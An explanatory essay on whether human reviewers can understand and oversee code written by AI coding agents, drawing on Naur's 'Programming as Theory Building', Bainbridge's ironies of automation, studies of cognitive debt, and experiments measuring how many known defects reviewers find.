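# Whether human reviewers of AI-written code can understand and oversee it

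## What code review is for, and what changes when an AI agent wrote the code

In code review, someone other than the author reads and judges a change to a program before the change joins the team's shared code. In 1976 Michael Fagan described a formal version in which a group met and went through a program line by line. Such meetings took a lot of time and were hard to schedule, and many organisations have since moved to a lighter process in which colleagues read the change on screen when they have time and leave comments beside the lines.

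Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all the code that reviewers read. Much of it now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps by reading files, writing code, running tests and submitting the result. People are still responsible for the software, and review is often their last chance to stop a bad change. Oversight means that the responsible people can notice when an AI system's work is wrong or unwanted, and can correct or stop it. Whether review gives them oversight depends on what reviewers do, and on how much of that relied on having a human author to talk to.

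### One small change with a human author

In a hypothetical example, a shop's staff can download the day's orders as a comma-separated text file. When a customer's address contains a comma, the rest of that row shifts into the wrong columns, and someone in the office asks for a fix.

The engineer who takes the job finds the function that writes the file. The standard fix is to put quotation marks around each address so that a spreadsheet treats it as one field. But she remembers that a warehouse program also reads the file and splits each line at every comma, even inside quotation marks, so she replaces the commas in addresses with semicolons. She adds a test that feeds in an address containing a comma and checks the output. Then she runs the project's full set of tests, called its test suite, and they all pass.

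Then she opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review. It contains a short description and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. A colleague reads the diff and asks in a comment why she did not simply use quotation marks. She explains about the warehouse, and he asks her to write that down next to the code. After she does, he approves the change, and she merges it into the version that everyone else builds on.

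The colleague's written question makes this a substantive review, which is a human review with at least one written comment. If he had only pressed the approve button, it would have been a silent approval. Because he asked, two people now know about the warehouse instead of one, though his question exposed no defect. A defect here is a fault that makes a program behave wrongly or insecurely, as distinct from a weakness of style or structure.

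### What reviewers want from review, and what they get

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft hoped to get from code review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code for 44% of the programmers. Code improvement, which covers readability, consistency and removing dead code, was the top reason for 39%, and finding a better solution was for 17%. Smaller groups ranked spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, or sharing ownership of the code first. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have ranked more than one reason first.) The survey probably understates how much people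 cared about learning. All but one of the interviewees brought it up without being asked, and one senior developer thought less of any review that taught the reviewer nothing about that part of the program.

The comments had a different make-up. About 29% concerned code improvement and only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Of the 78 comments about defects, 6 dealt with high-level problems and 5 with security. These shares don't measure how many defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the changes contained. A low count could in principle mean clean code, and issues settled face to face left no comment to count. Still, the interviews also suggest that some reviewers missed serious problems, as developers complained of colleagues who picked at formatting and overlooked security flaws.

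Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that finding defects takes more understanding than reviewers have. Programmers in the survey rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding of a change, well above code improvement. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Requests for clarification and the replies to them were the second largest category of comments. When the written description was not enough, reviewers went to ask the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. One senior developer said the hardest part of a review was "understanding the reason of the change".

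It is generally hard to tell from code why it was written the way it was. LaToza's 2025 lecture, *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, lists questions about code that developers had found hard to answer. The largest of the 21 groups of questions concerns rationale: why someone did it this way, why not some other way, and whether an oddity was deliberate or a hack. The slides also illustrate that comprehension, meaning how well a person can infer what code does and why, depends heavily on what the reader already knows. An experienced developer read a function for one minute and said it was "just updating a cache". Less experienced developers read the same function for 10 or 12 minutes and described its steps but did not work out its purpose.

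### The same change from a coding agent

*Agentic Programming* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes the usual routine. A programmer writes a prompt, often with saved documents of guidelines attached. The agent creates and modifies files, runs the code, evaluates the test results and carries on, sometimes for a long time. Then people review the code and the results. (In "vibe coding", by contrast, people do not look at the code at all.)

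In the shop, someone pastes the office's complaint into the agent. The agent finds the function, puts quotation marks around every address, writes a test, runs the test suite and opens a pull request with a clear description. The reviewer sees a competent, standard repair with a passing test and approves it. The next morning, the warehouse program, which has no rule for quotation marks, still cuts the addresses in two and now also prints stray quotation marks on the labels.

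An agent might have caught the problem if its files had included the warehouse program or a guideline that mentioned it, and a newly hired engineer might well have missed it. But a reviewer can ask the engineer why she chose quotation marks, and she will remember the answer next time. It is less clear whom to ask about the agent's code. The person who typed the request knows what she wanted but may never have thought about quotation marks. The agent will give an explanation if asked, but even a plausible one may not be the reason the code was written that way. LaToza leaves this as an open problem, because a tool that works out its answers from the code can take on any question, but it is hard to see why people should trust an answer that no developer has signed off on.

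When an agent writes the code, it is harder to say who the author is. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public pull requests on GitHub. They found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work.

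Agents also change how fast code arrives for review. A person who spends a day on a change has usually thought about each line, and she cannot produce changes much faster than her colleagues can read them. An agent's code can arrive before anyone has thought it through, and faster than people can read it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes human review as a new bottleneck inside the company.

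Many of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed had someone check formatting and naming, sometimes as the first pass over a change. Reviewers probably also took sloppiness at that stage as a sign that the author had been careless elsewhere. An agent can write tidy code and a fluent description whether or not the change is sound, so this sign is much less useful. This is an inference from how people reviewed code before agents, not a measured effect. Tidy code could also help reviewers. Bacchelli and Bird wanted tools to handle style and small slips so that reviewers could look for subtler defects, and tidy code from an agent might free them in the same way, provided they use the spare attention for the harder problems.

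The reviewer in the shop faces these difficulties even if the agent's code is as good as a person's. Anthropic reports that many of its staff, though not all, now judge Claude's code to be roughly as good as the code people write there, but this is the company's opinion of its own product.

### How much of the code is AI-written

Here, "AI-written code" means code written mostly by a model, whether or not a person prompted, edited or approved it. Companies that publish figures on AI-written code each count it differently, and outsiders cannot check the figures.

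Even within Anthropic, estimates of how much code Claude writes vary considerably with what is counted. As of May 2026, the company attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged to production. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as giving a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, put Claude's share of his own code at 100%.

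In *Cloud Next ‘26*, a summary of a company conference in April, Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) reports that 75% of all new code at Google is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 25%. Pichai does not explain whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how much an engineer must edit AI-generated code before it no longer counts as AI-generated, so Anthropic's 80% is not enough to rank it above Google. The measure may also be falling out of use. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, a second-hand report from October, writes that Pichai called the percentage no longer relevant and said Google tracks productivity and quality instead.

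Both companies sell coding tools, so they have a reason to report large numbers. Even if the figures are considerably inflated, models probably still write most of the new code at both. The phrase "approved by engineers" in Google's statement is more interesting, because it could mean anything from an hour of careful reading to approval without comment.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

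Psychologists studied how people supervise automatic systems long before AI agents wrote code. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect trouble. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Manual skills fade without use. People learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results, so the first supervisors, who used to run the plant by hand, rely on a skill that their successors will not have. And where the computer decides because human judgement is not good enough, the supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible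 task". The half-hour limit applies loosely at best to code reviewers, who can reread the code, run it and delay the merge while they think. Her point about knowledge applies much more directly, since programmers too have learned their systems largely by working on them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to miss problems it does not flag. In code review, the aid might be a passing test suite, the agent's own summary of its change, or comments from a second AI system. Bainbridge described something close to this when she wrote that operators will not monitor a controller effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. A reviewer who quickly accepts an agent's two-hundredth change because the first 199 were fine may be judging the risk sensibly, so quick acceptance alone does not prove bias. Showing bias requires cases in which the aid is wrong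 or overlooks a fault, and a comparison with people who worked without it. People can also rely too little on an aid. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Three questions about oversight

If an address in the shop's file contains a quotation mark as well as a comma, the agent's repair may fail, because a quotation mark inside a quoted field needs special treatment. A reviewer who thinks of this case can spot the defect in the diff. Researchers can test fairly directly whether reviewers find such defects, by planting known ones and counting how many reviewers notice them.

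The warehouse problem is different because the diff alone doesn't reveal it. The reviewer has to know what else reads the file. It is harder to measure whether reviewers can judge how a change fits the system around it. A passing test suite is weak evidence that the change fits, since the shop's tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

The last question is whether anyone on the team will still understand the system well enough to direct it after months or years of changes by agents. Suppose the agents keep making changes, most of them good, and the engineer who remembered the warehouse leaves. Somebody still has to decide whether to replace the file format, what to ask the agents for and when to reject their work. Those decisions require what the computer scientist Peter Naur called a theory of the program, the knowledge that lets a programmer explain the program, justify its parts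 and see how it should be changed. Developers have begun to use the terms "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" for the gap between how well a team understands its software and how well it needs to. A team could catch nearly every defect and still be losing that understanding, and it might not find out until it had to make one of those decisions.

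## Naur's compiler: why a program's text did not carry its design

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which he first gave as a conference keynote in Copenhagen in August 1984, now comes up often in arguments about coding agents. Naur held that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He started from two cases he had seen himself or heard about from people directly involved.

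### Two groups and one compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a modestly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's. Under a contract, group A handed over the full documentation, including annotated program text and much written discussion of the design, and advised group B personally.

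During the design work, group B sent group A its proposals for fitting in the extensions. In several major cases, the proposals did not use the compiler's existing facilities, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B instead wanted to add patches to the compiler that, in Naur's judgement, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

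Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without any help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made that structure useless.

Naur told this story to make a point about documentation, but it also describes a successful review. Nothing in his account suggests that the patches would have made the compiler produce wrong output, so a reviewer looking only for defects might have approved them. Group A was judging whether the changes fitted the system. Its members could do that because they had built the system, and it also helped that they saw proposals before anyone had written much code. A person who reviews an agent's pull request usually gets a finished change. Her position is much like group A's if she has worked on the system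 for years, but if she joined last month, she is more like one member of group B checking another.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a similar review from the present day. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three established open-source projects to review 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed an automated grader built from tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written a change. They would have refused roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged). Some refusals were for plain defects that the tests had missed, and others were for verbose code or ignored project standards, so the result doesn't show how often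 the changes harmed the design. The agents also had only one attempt each and could not respond to comments, and the newest model dated from late 2025.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on the annotated program text and what they already knew, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the installations for customers had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly got stuck. The first group could usually see which part of the documentation they had misunderstood, and cleared it up easily.

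### What the programmers knew

Naur called this kind of knowledge a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (*The Concept of Mind*, 1949). In Ryle's sense, a theory is closer to an ability than to a set of statements. Someone who fishes well and corrects her mistakes is acting intelligently, even if she can't say much about how she does it. Someone who has a theory can also explain what she does, justify it, and answer questions and objections. Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. To have the theory, a student must be able to do more than recite that force equals mass times acceleration. She must also see how the law applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and recognise new cases where it applies.

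According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do things that go beyond anything in the documents. For example, the engineer in the shop, who put semicolons into addresses because of the warehouse program, can explain how her program relates to the world: which people and machines use the file, what each part of the code does for them, and what the program can safely ignore. She can also justify the code, including the odd semicolons. Even if she defends it by citing a general design rule, she has to judge for herself that the rule applies.

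She can also respond sensibly to a new request. Suppose the office asks for a column with customers' delivery notes. She sees that the notes are like the addresses, because customers type commas into both and the warehouse program will split both at the commas. Naur thought that modifying a program depends mostly on seeing such similarities between a new demand and what the program already does.

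Naur also thought that nobody can reduce a programmer's sense of similarity to rules, just as people recognise faces, tunes and the taste of a wine without being able to state the criteria they use. Ryle argued more generally that acting intelligently cannot always mean following a rule. People can follow any rule well or badly, so they would need further rules for following the first ones, and so on forever.

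Someone who later reads the engineer's comment beside the code learns about the warehouse, but still has to notice that delivery notes raise the same problem. That is easy in a small program with one such comment. Group B was working with a large compiler and failed to notice which of its many facilities suited the group's extensions, although the documentation covered those facilities.

### Life, death and revival

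If the theory exists only in people, a program's future depends on its team. Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and nobody may notice that it is dead until someone asks for a modification and no one can give an intelligent answer.

New programmers keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance. Reading the code and the documents is not enough. Naur therefore called it "strictly impossible" to revive a dead program by re-establishing its theory from the documentation alone. He advised a new team to throw the old text away and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less.

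Naur then softened this claim, saying he expected that a new team would nearly always have some knowledge from the old one. He also described reviving a dead program as something people might attempt in exceptional situations, at a high cost, and with the risk that the new theory would differ from the original and conflict with parts of the code. So a new team can apparently form a theory of a dead program, but it can't count on that theory matching the original programmers'.

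One online copy of Naur's essay includes an abstract and a closing part that are not in the 1985 publication. The abstract is about how losing the people means losing the program. The closing part, called "Applying 'Theory Building'", discusses Extreme Programming, a way of working that Kent Beck set out in a book in 1999. It probably comes from a book extract by Alistair Cockburn, which a note on another copy of the essay gives as the source of that copy's text. The closing part is more hopeful than Naur was. According to this part, a good metaphor, a description of each major component and a few drawings take the next team a long way towards a useful theory.

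### A change that passes every test and damages the design

Naur wrote that a program can usually be modified in many different ways, "all correct" if judged only by the program's behaviour. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck onto it, and only a person who has the theory of the program can tell them apart.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a task to build a tool for searching source code in several stages. At first the tool handles only Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches for structural patterns, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java.

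Suppose the engineer who wrote the Python version expected to support more languages. She put everything specific to Python into one module, which converts a file into a common form that the rest of the program works on. The next request is for JavaScript. One programmer adds a JavaScript module beside the Python one. Another adds a branch to the main search function that runs a separate JavaScript search if the file name ends in ".js". Both versions find all the known matches in the JavaScript test files and still pass the Python tests. The diff with the branch may even be shorter and easier to read.

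Copying the branch causes trouble later. With the common form, six languages and three features (text search, structural patterns and automatic fixes) need six modules and three pieces of shared code, nine in total. If each programmer copies the branch instead, the program can end up with eighteen pieces of code, one for every combination of language and feature, and a mistake in the pattern matching may need fixing in six places. A reviewer has to know the design to ask why the JavaScript code isn't in a module, because the diff shows only a correct branch with passing tests.

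Calling this damage involves some guesswork. If nobody asks for a third language, the branch does little harm. Naur made the same point about flexibility, which costs money to build in and is useful only if the program later needs it. But knowing what the office is likely to ask for next is part of the theory.

Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models work through 36 such problems, with 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent received the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. To track the design, they weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 160, and ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each have a combined weight of 160. A program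 made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. In one solution to the code-search task, a function reached 117 lines, with a branch for every kind of rule. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, and the human projects deteriorated less often and by less. When agents were told to write well-structured code, their code started out better but got worse just as quickly.

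This is suggestive evidence for Naur, but it has gaps. Erosion measures how tangled the code is, which is a rough stand-in for whether a change fits the design, and Naur held that no formula could measure fit. Most of the eroding programs were also failing tests, since even the best model passed all the tests at only 14.8% of stages. The models also differed a lot, with GPT 5.5 averaging 0.49 on erosion and Opus 4.7 averaging 0.76, so newer models may well do better.

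### Who holds the theory when an agent writes the code?

The person who prompts the agent may hold the theory of the program. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke, a software engineer, describes running two or three agents at once and comparing what they produce with his own mental model of the system. He rejects about 80% at a glance and reviews the rest carefully, and about half of that ends up in a pull request. He grants that his model is less detailed than when he wrote every line, but says he could not reject so much if the model weren't his own. The figures are his own estimates, but the work he describes is what group A did. He leaves open how a programmer who started with agents would get such a model, which is the difficulty Bainbridge saw for operators who had never run a plant by hand.

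The reviewer may hold the theory even if the prompter does not, provided she has worked on the system and still does. In that case, she does for the agent's code what group A did for group B's.

People disagree about whether the agent itself can hold a theory. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, says it cannot. He quotes Ryle's comparison with a farmer, who must dig and roll a path before he can stroll along it. Dave argues that people get a theory by doing the work of building it, while language models only take in the text that other people's work left behind. He regards an agent's apparent ability to explain a program as an illusion.

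That argument works better against a model that only predicts text than against a coding agent. An agent looking for a fault makes a guess, runs the code to test it, and tries another if the guess was wrong. Goedecke reports that he races agents to find faults and sometimes loses. At least some of what the agents do seems to count as digging. Ryle's views also fit poorly with the claim that something can appear to have a theory without having one. He wrote his book to oppose the idea of a hidden inner process behind intelligent behaviour, and he explained having a theory largely by what a person can do and say. If an agent could reliably do and say the same things, a follower of Ryle would need some further reason to deny that it has a theory.

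Researchers can test whether agents do these things reliably. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) had six leading models explore artificial programs, with a limit on how many files they could open, and periodically write down what they believed about the architecture. One smaller model kept its beliefs stable throughout, while a larger model from the same family forgot components it had already found. A map of components is only part of a theory in Naur's sense because it leaves out the reasons for the design, but the result suggests that reliability varies between models.

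Even an agent that builds a good theory normally loses it when the session ends, which Goedecke considers the bigger problem. The next session starts from the files, as a new team would. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes, consistent with Naur, that the programmer has to keep the theory because the model does not learn from a session. But it also holds, against Naur, that well-written prose can convey a theory effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and takes the opposite position to Naur's. It argues that since agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory must be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it.

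Agents need a theory in the code, but that does not show that the code contains one. In the shop example, the code does not explain the semicolons unless someone writes a comment. Group B's successors could see the compiler's original structure in its text, but their additions still made that structure ineffective.

The last possibility is that nobody holds the theory. Someone pastes in a complaint, an agent fixes the problem, a reviewer approves the fix without comment, and the session ends. After enough changes like this, the program is dead in Naur's sense, even if it still works and nobody has left the company.

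### How much of Naur's argument survives

Goedecke and others reply that no programmer has ever understood everything, since all of them rely on operating systems and libraries they have never read. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, calls abstraction "a license to forget" because it lets people think about one layer while ignoring those beneath it. This is a good answer to the passage where Naur wanted the programmer to be able to explain every part of the program text. It is a weaker answer to the compiler case, because group B failed to see which of the compiler's main facilities it should use, and that is more than a fine detail. But Haldar also says that people can forget what a compiler does because they trust its output, and he does not think most agent-written code is reliable enough for that yet. Until it is, someone has to choose which code can safely be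 ignored, and the warehouse program would have looked like a safe choice.

A stronger objection is that people regularly take over unfamiliar code. Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, reports that at large technology companies it is not unusual for everyone who knew a codebase to have left. He has taken over such code himself by following one path through the program from end to end, then working outwards with careful changes. He also thinks Naur's alternative of rewriting the program from scratch is hopeless for large systems, because users depend on thousands of odd cases that no team could reproduce. Successful rewrites replace one piece at a time, which already requires the ability to change the old system.

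Jani Hartikainen answered him in CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). He reads Naur as saying that people can learn a codebase by building a new theory of it, but cannot recover the original theory or the thinking that went into it. This reading fits Naur's softer sentences and preserves his claim of impossibility, but makes that claim much less important. The people responsible for a system can oversee it without the original theory if they have one good enough to direct the next change, and Goedecke's experience suggests that a capable engineer can often get there from the code. Hartikainen's defence of rewriting is weaker. He thinks a program rewritten from scratch would clearly be better, but it would not handle the odd cases until users complained about each one.

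So "strictly impossible" is too strong as practical advice, but Naur's warning about the effort involved still holds. Goedecke says that taking over abandoned code takes time and that building a theory from code alone is difficult. Agents can make this easier by helping a newcomer find her way around quickly, as Goedecke notes. But if an agent wrote the code and nobody thought about it, the work may be harder, because there may be no former team member to ask and no human reasons to find.

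Two anecdotes also can't establish an impossibility. Naur gave no counts and no comparison, and group B had personal advice throughout, so nobody learned how it would have fared with the documents alone. The documents may also have been poor guides. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics reads the case as one where group B had the same information as group A but could not tell which parts mattered. On that reading, documentation that led newcomers to the right facility might have worked, and the problem was partly one of teaching.

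Naur based his claim on an argument about similarity as well as on anecdotes, but the argument has a gap. Programs now recognise faces by learning from many examples, though nobody has ever written down the criteria, so a program can have an ability that is hard to express as rules. Perhaps an agent could learn in a similar way which changes fit a particular system. It would have far fewer examples, because each system has only one history, and many of the reasons behind it were never recorded in the files. Even so, it is hard to dispute Naur's observation that people can have all the documents, work hard, and still propose changes that spoil the design, while people who know the system see the harm at once. This happened with group B, and METR's maintainers may have been spotting similar harm.

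### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, wrote the best-known restatement of Naur for the era of AI agents. Her paper *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) begins with a team of students building a software product in her course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

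Programmers use "technical debt", a metaphor Ward Cunningham coined in 1992, for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds two more kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is the lack of any written record of the goals, limits and reasons that should guide the system. In the shop, a team that had forgotten why addresses contain semicolons would have cognitive debt. If nobody had written the reason down, the team would also have intent debt, and neither a new engineer nor an agent could look the reason up.

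The debts make one another worse. When the reasons behind a system are missing, newcomers misunderstand it and write worse code, which is harder to understand. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt, because it can tidy code and write tests, while increasing the other two. A person who accepts an agent's code may miss some of the understanding they would have built by writing it themselves, even messily.

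Naur classed programs as living or dead, whereas cognitive debt is a matter of degree. Storey says that no single person needs to understand everything, as long as the team as a whole understands enough to make changes safely. This answers the objection that nobody understands everything anyway. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) also defines the debt relative to what the work requires. The practitioners it covers describe gaps in their understanding that become apparent when they have to change or explain code, which is also when Naur expected people to discover that a program was dead.

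The term "cognitive debt" has other uses. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment on how well developers understand code they produced themselves, traces one of them to a study in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. In that study, cognitive debt means a decline in one person's mental engagement and skills. A team can accumulate cognitive debt in Storey's sense when people leave or never discuss the design, even if no one becomes less skilled.

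Storey's account is no stronger as evidence than Naur's. It concerns one group of students in a hurry, who might have had the same problem without AI. She acknowledges that developers have always worked with partial understanding, but says the gap can now grow faster and be harder to notice. That is plausible, but she offers no measurements to support it.

The compiler case also raises a problem for her remedies. For intent debt, she recommends written specifications, tests that express a purpose, and records of each decision with the reasons and the rejected options. Such records might have helped the agent in the shop, but group B had long written discussions of the design and still missed what mattered in them. For cognitive debt, she therefore recommends practices that make people think, such as having developers explain code they did not write. She warns teams against letting AI produce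 these explanations for them, because they could then have documents that suggest understanding when nobody has worked to understand the code.

Haldar compares the debt to a mortgage, and points out that a young company racing to find customers may sensibly take it on to move faster and deal with it later. Storey accepts that a team can take on cognitive debt deliberately, and leaves open how much is acceptable. But unlike most borrowers, a team may not know how much it owes. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt an AI's answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong, so a team with a lot of this debt may believe it understands its system well.

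Among other practices, she recommends ordinary code review by people, since it spreads understanding as well as catching defects. How much understanding a review spreads depends on what the reviewer does, and an approval without comments may spread very little.

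## How many defects human reviewers find: experiments with known faults

It is hard to measure how much understanding a review spreads, but researchers can more easily count how many defects reviewers catch in code with known faults. Some of these faults are the original programmer's mistakes, and the researchers plant the others. The experiments described here all used human-written code. They show how well people review such code, which is a fairer standard for reviewers of AI-written code than perfection. The faults were honest mistakes or imitations of them, not flaws that somebody had tried to hide.

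### Half the faults in four small programs

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared reading code with running it, using 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals had ten years' experience on average. The four programs, each under 400 lines, contained 34 faults in total. One program was a text formatter derived from one Peter Naur published in 1969. If a word was too long for the line, the formatter printed its error message once for every extra character.

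Each person used a different method on each of three programs. Code readers got the source code and a specification of what the program should do. Without running the program, they worked out what each small part did, combined the parts into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. Functional testers ran the program on inputs they chose based on the specification, without seeing the code. Structural testers read the code and wrote tests that together ran every statement.

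Code readers found about 54% of the faults. The professionals found about 60% by reading and 44% by testing. Among the students, reading had no clear advantage over functional testing. Earlier experiments also gave conflicting results about which method works better, so the 60% figure is more useful here than the comparison with testing.

The source code had no comments, which Basili and Selby call a worst case for readers, so 60% may be too low for well-documented code. In other ways the task was easier than a normal review. The programs were short, the specifications were precise, and the participants had set aside time to look for faults, while reviewers at work often have a vague description and other work waiting.

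Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. On average over all three methods, the professionals guessed 75% but had found 50%. Code readers' guesses correlated fairly well with their results, while functional testers' guesses had no relation to theirs. Even when a fault showed in the output of their own tests, testers overlooked it about 30% of the time.

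### Security flaws, with and without a prompt

Reviewers can miss a fault they would easily recognise because they are looking for something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. Eighty participants got code that was open to SQL injection. It pasted whatever the user typed as an employee number into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command instead. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

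Both flaws can be fixed in much the same way, by checking what the user typed. But SQL injection is in the textbooks, and 65% of the reviewers who had it in their code found it. Only 21% found the unchecked number (14 of 66, although the paper's text gives 18%). Both versions also had an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it, a rate close to that of Basili and Selby's participants.

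Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Twenty of them found it, and 60 never did.

A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of mentioning security to reviewers before they start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's password into a log in plain text. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to break. One group got no special instruction. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability.

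The table shows the results of both experiments. In the 2021 experiment, the same people looked twice, so the last column includes those who had already found the flaw the first time. In the 2022 experiment, the two columns show separate groups.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
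| Password in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated scrambling method (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

In their abstract, Braz and colleagues write that the instruction increased the probability of detection eight times. The eight is a ratio of odds, which are the number of flaws found divided by the number missed. The rise in the share of flaws found is smaller, though still large. Reviewers without the instruction found 12% of the flaws they could have found, and those with it found 54%, about four and a half times as many. (The 54% includes two groups who also had a checklist.)

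The checklists did not help reviewers significantly more than simply mentioning security did. One had 22 questions, and the other had only seven, all relevant to the change and together covering both flaws. Many reviewers seem to have missed the flaws mainly because they weren't thinking about security, since they knew enough to recognise them once somebody mentioned it.

Attention can't explain all the misses, though. Most of the instructed reviewers who overlooked the outdated method said they missed it because they lacked knowledge or experience. The only person who noticed the password in the log without a prompt worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of logging. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

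A prompt may also lead reviewers to miss other defects. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who went back to look for the vulnerability reported the ordinary bug they had missed the first time. Some who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability and stopped there. Comments from an AI reviewer might likewise steer people towards what the comments mention and away from the rest. A prompt also requires somebody to know what to warn about. "Look for security problems" is a sensible instruction for a registration form, but it would not have helped the reviewer in the shop think of the warehouse program.

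Reviewers at work may do better or worse than this. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment finished it, and they were probably more interested in code review than the rest. But they had never seen the code before, could not ask its author anything, and faced no consequences if they missed a flaw. All the faults were visible in the code on the screen, so these experiments test only whether reviewers can find defects there.

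### What gets changed during real reviews

In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied how review changes code in working projects. They compared the code that programmers first submitted with the code that reviewers finally accepted, and sorted more than 1,400 differences by type. This let them include corrections that nobody had asked for in writing, which Bacchelli and Bird could not detect by counting comments at Microsoft. These unrequested corrections made up between 10% and 22% of the changes, and programmers had apparently made most of them on their own initiative.

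Beller and colleagues looked for projects to study among over 30 that claimed to do code review, but only two reviewed every change. These were ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules.

About three-quarters of the changes made the code easier to maintain without altering what it did (81% and 75% in two samples from ConQAT, and 69% in GROMACS). Corrections to explanatory comments in the code were the largest category, at about 20% of all changes, and renaming made up about 10%. The other quarter of the changes altered how the program behaved. Beller and colleagues counted a change as functional if it could have gone in either group, so the true functional share may be a little lower.

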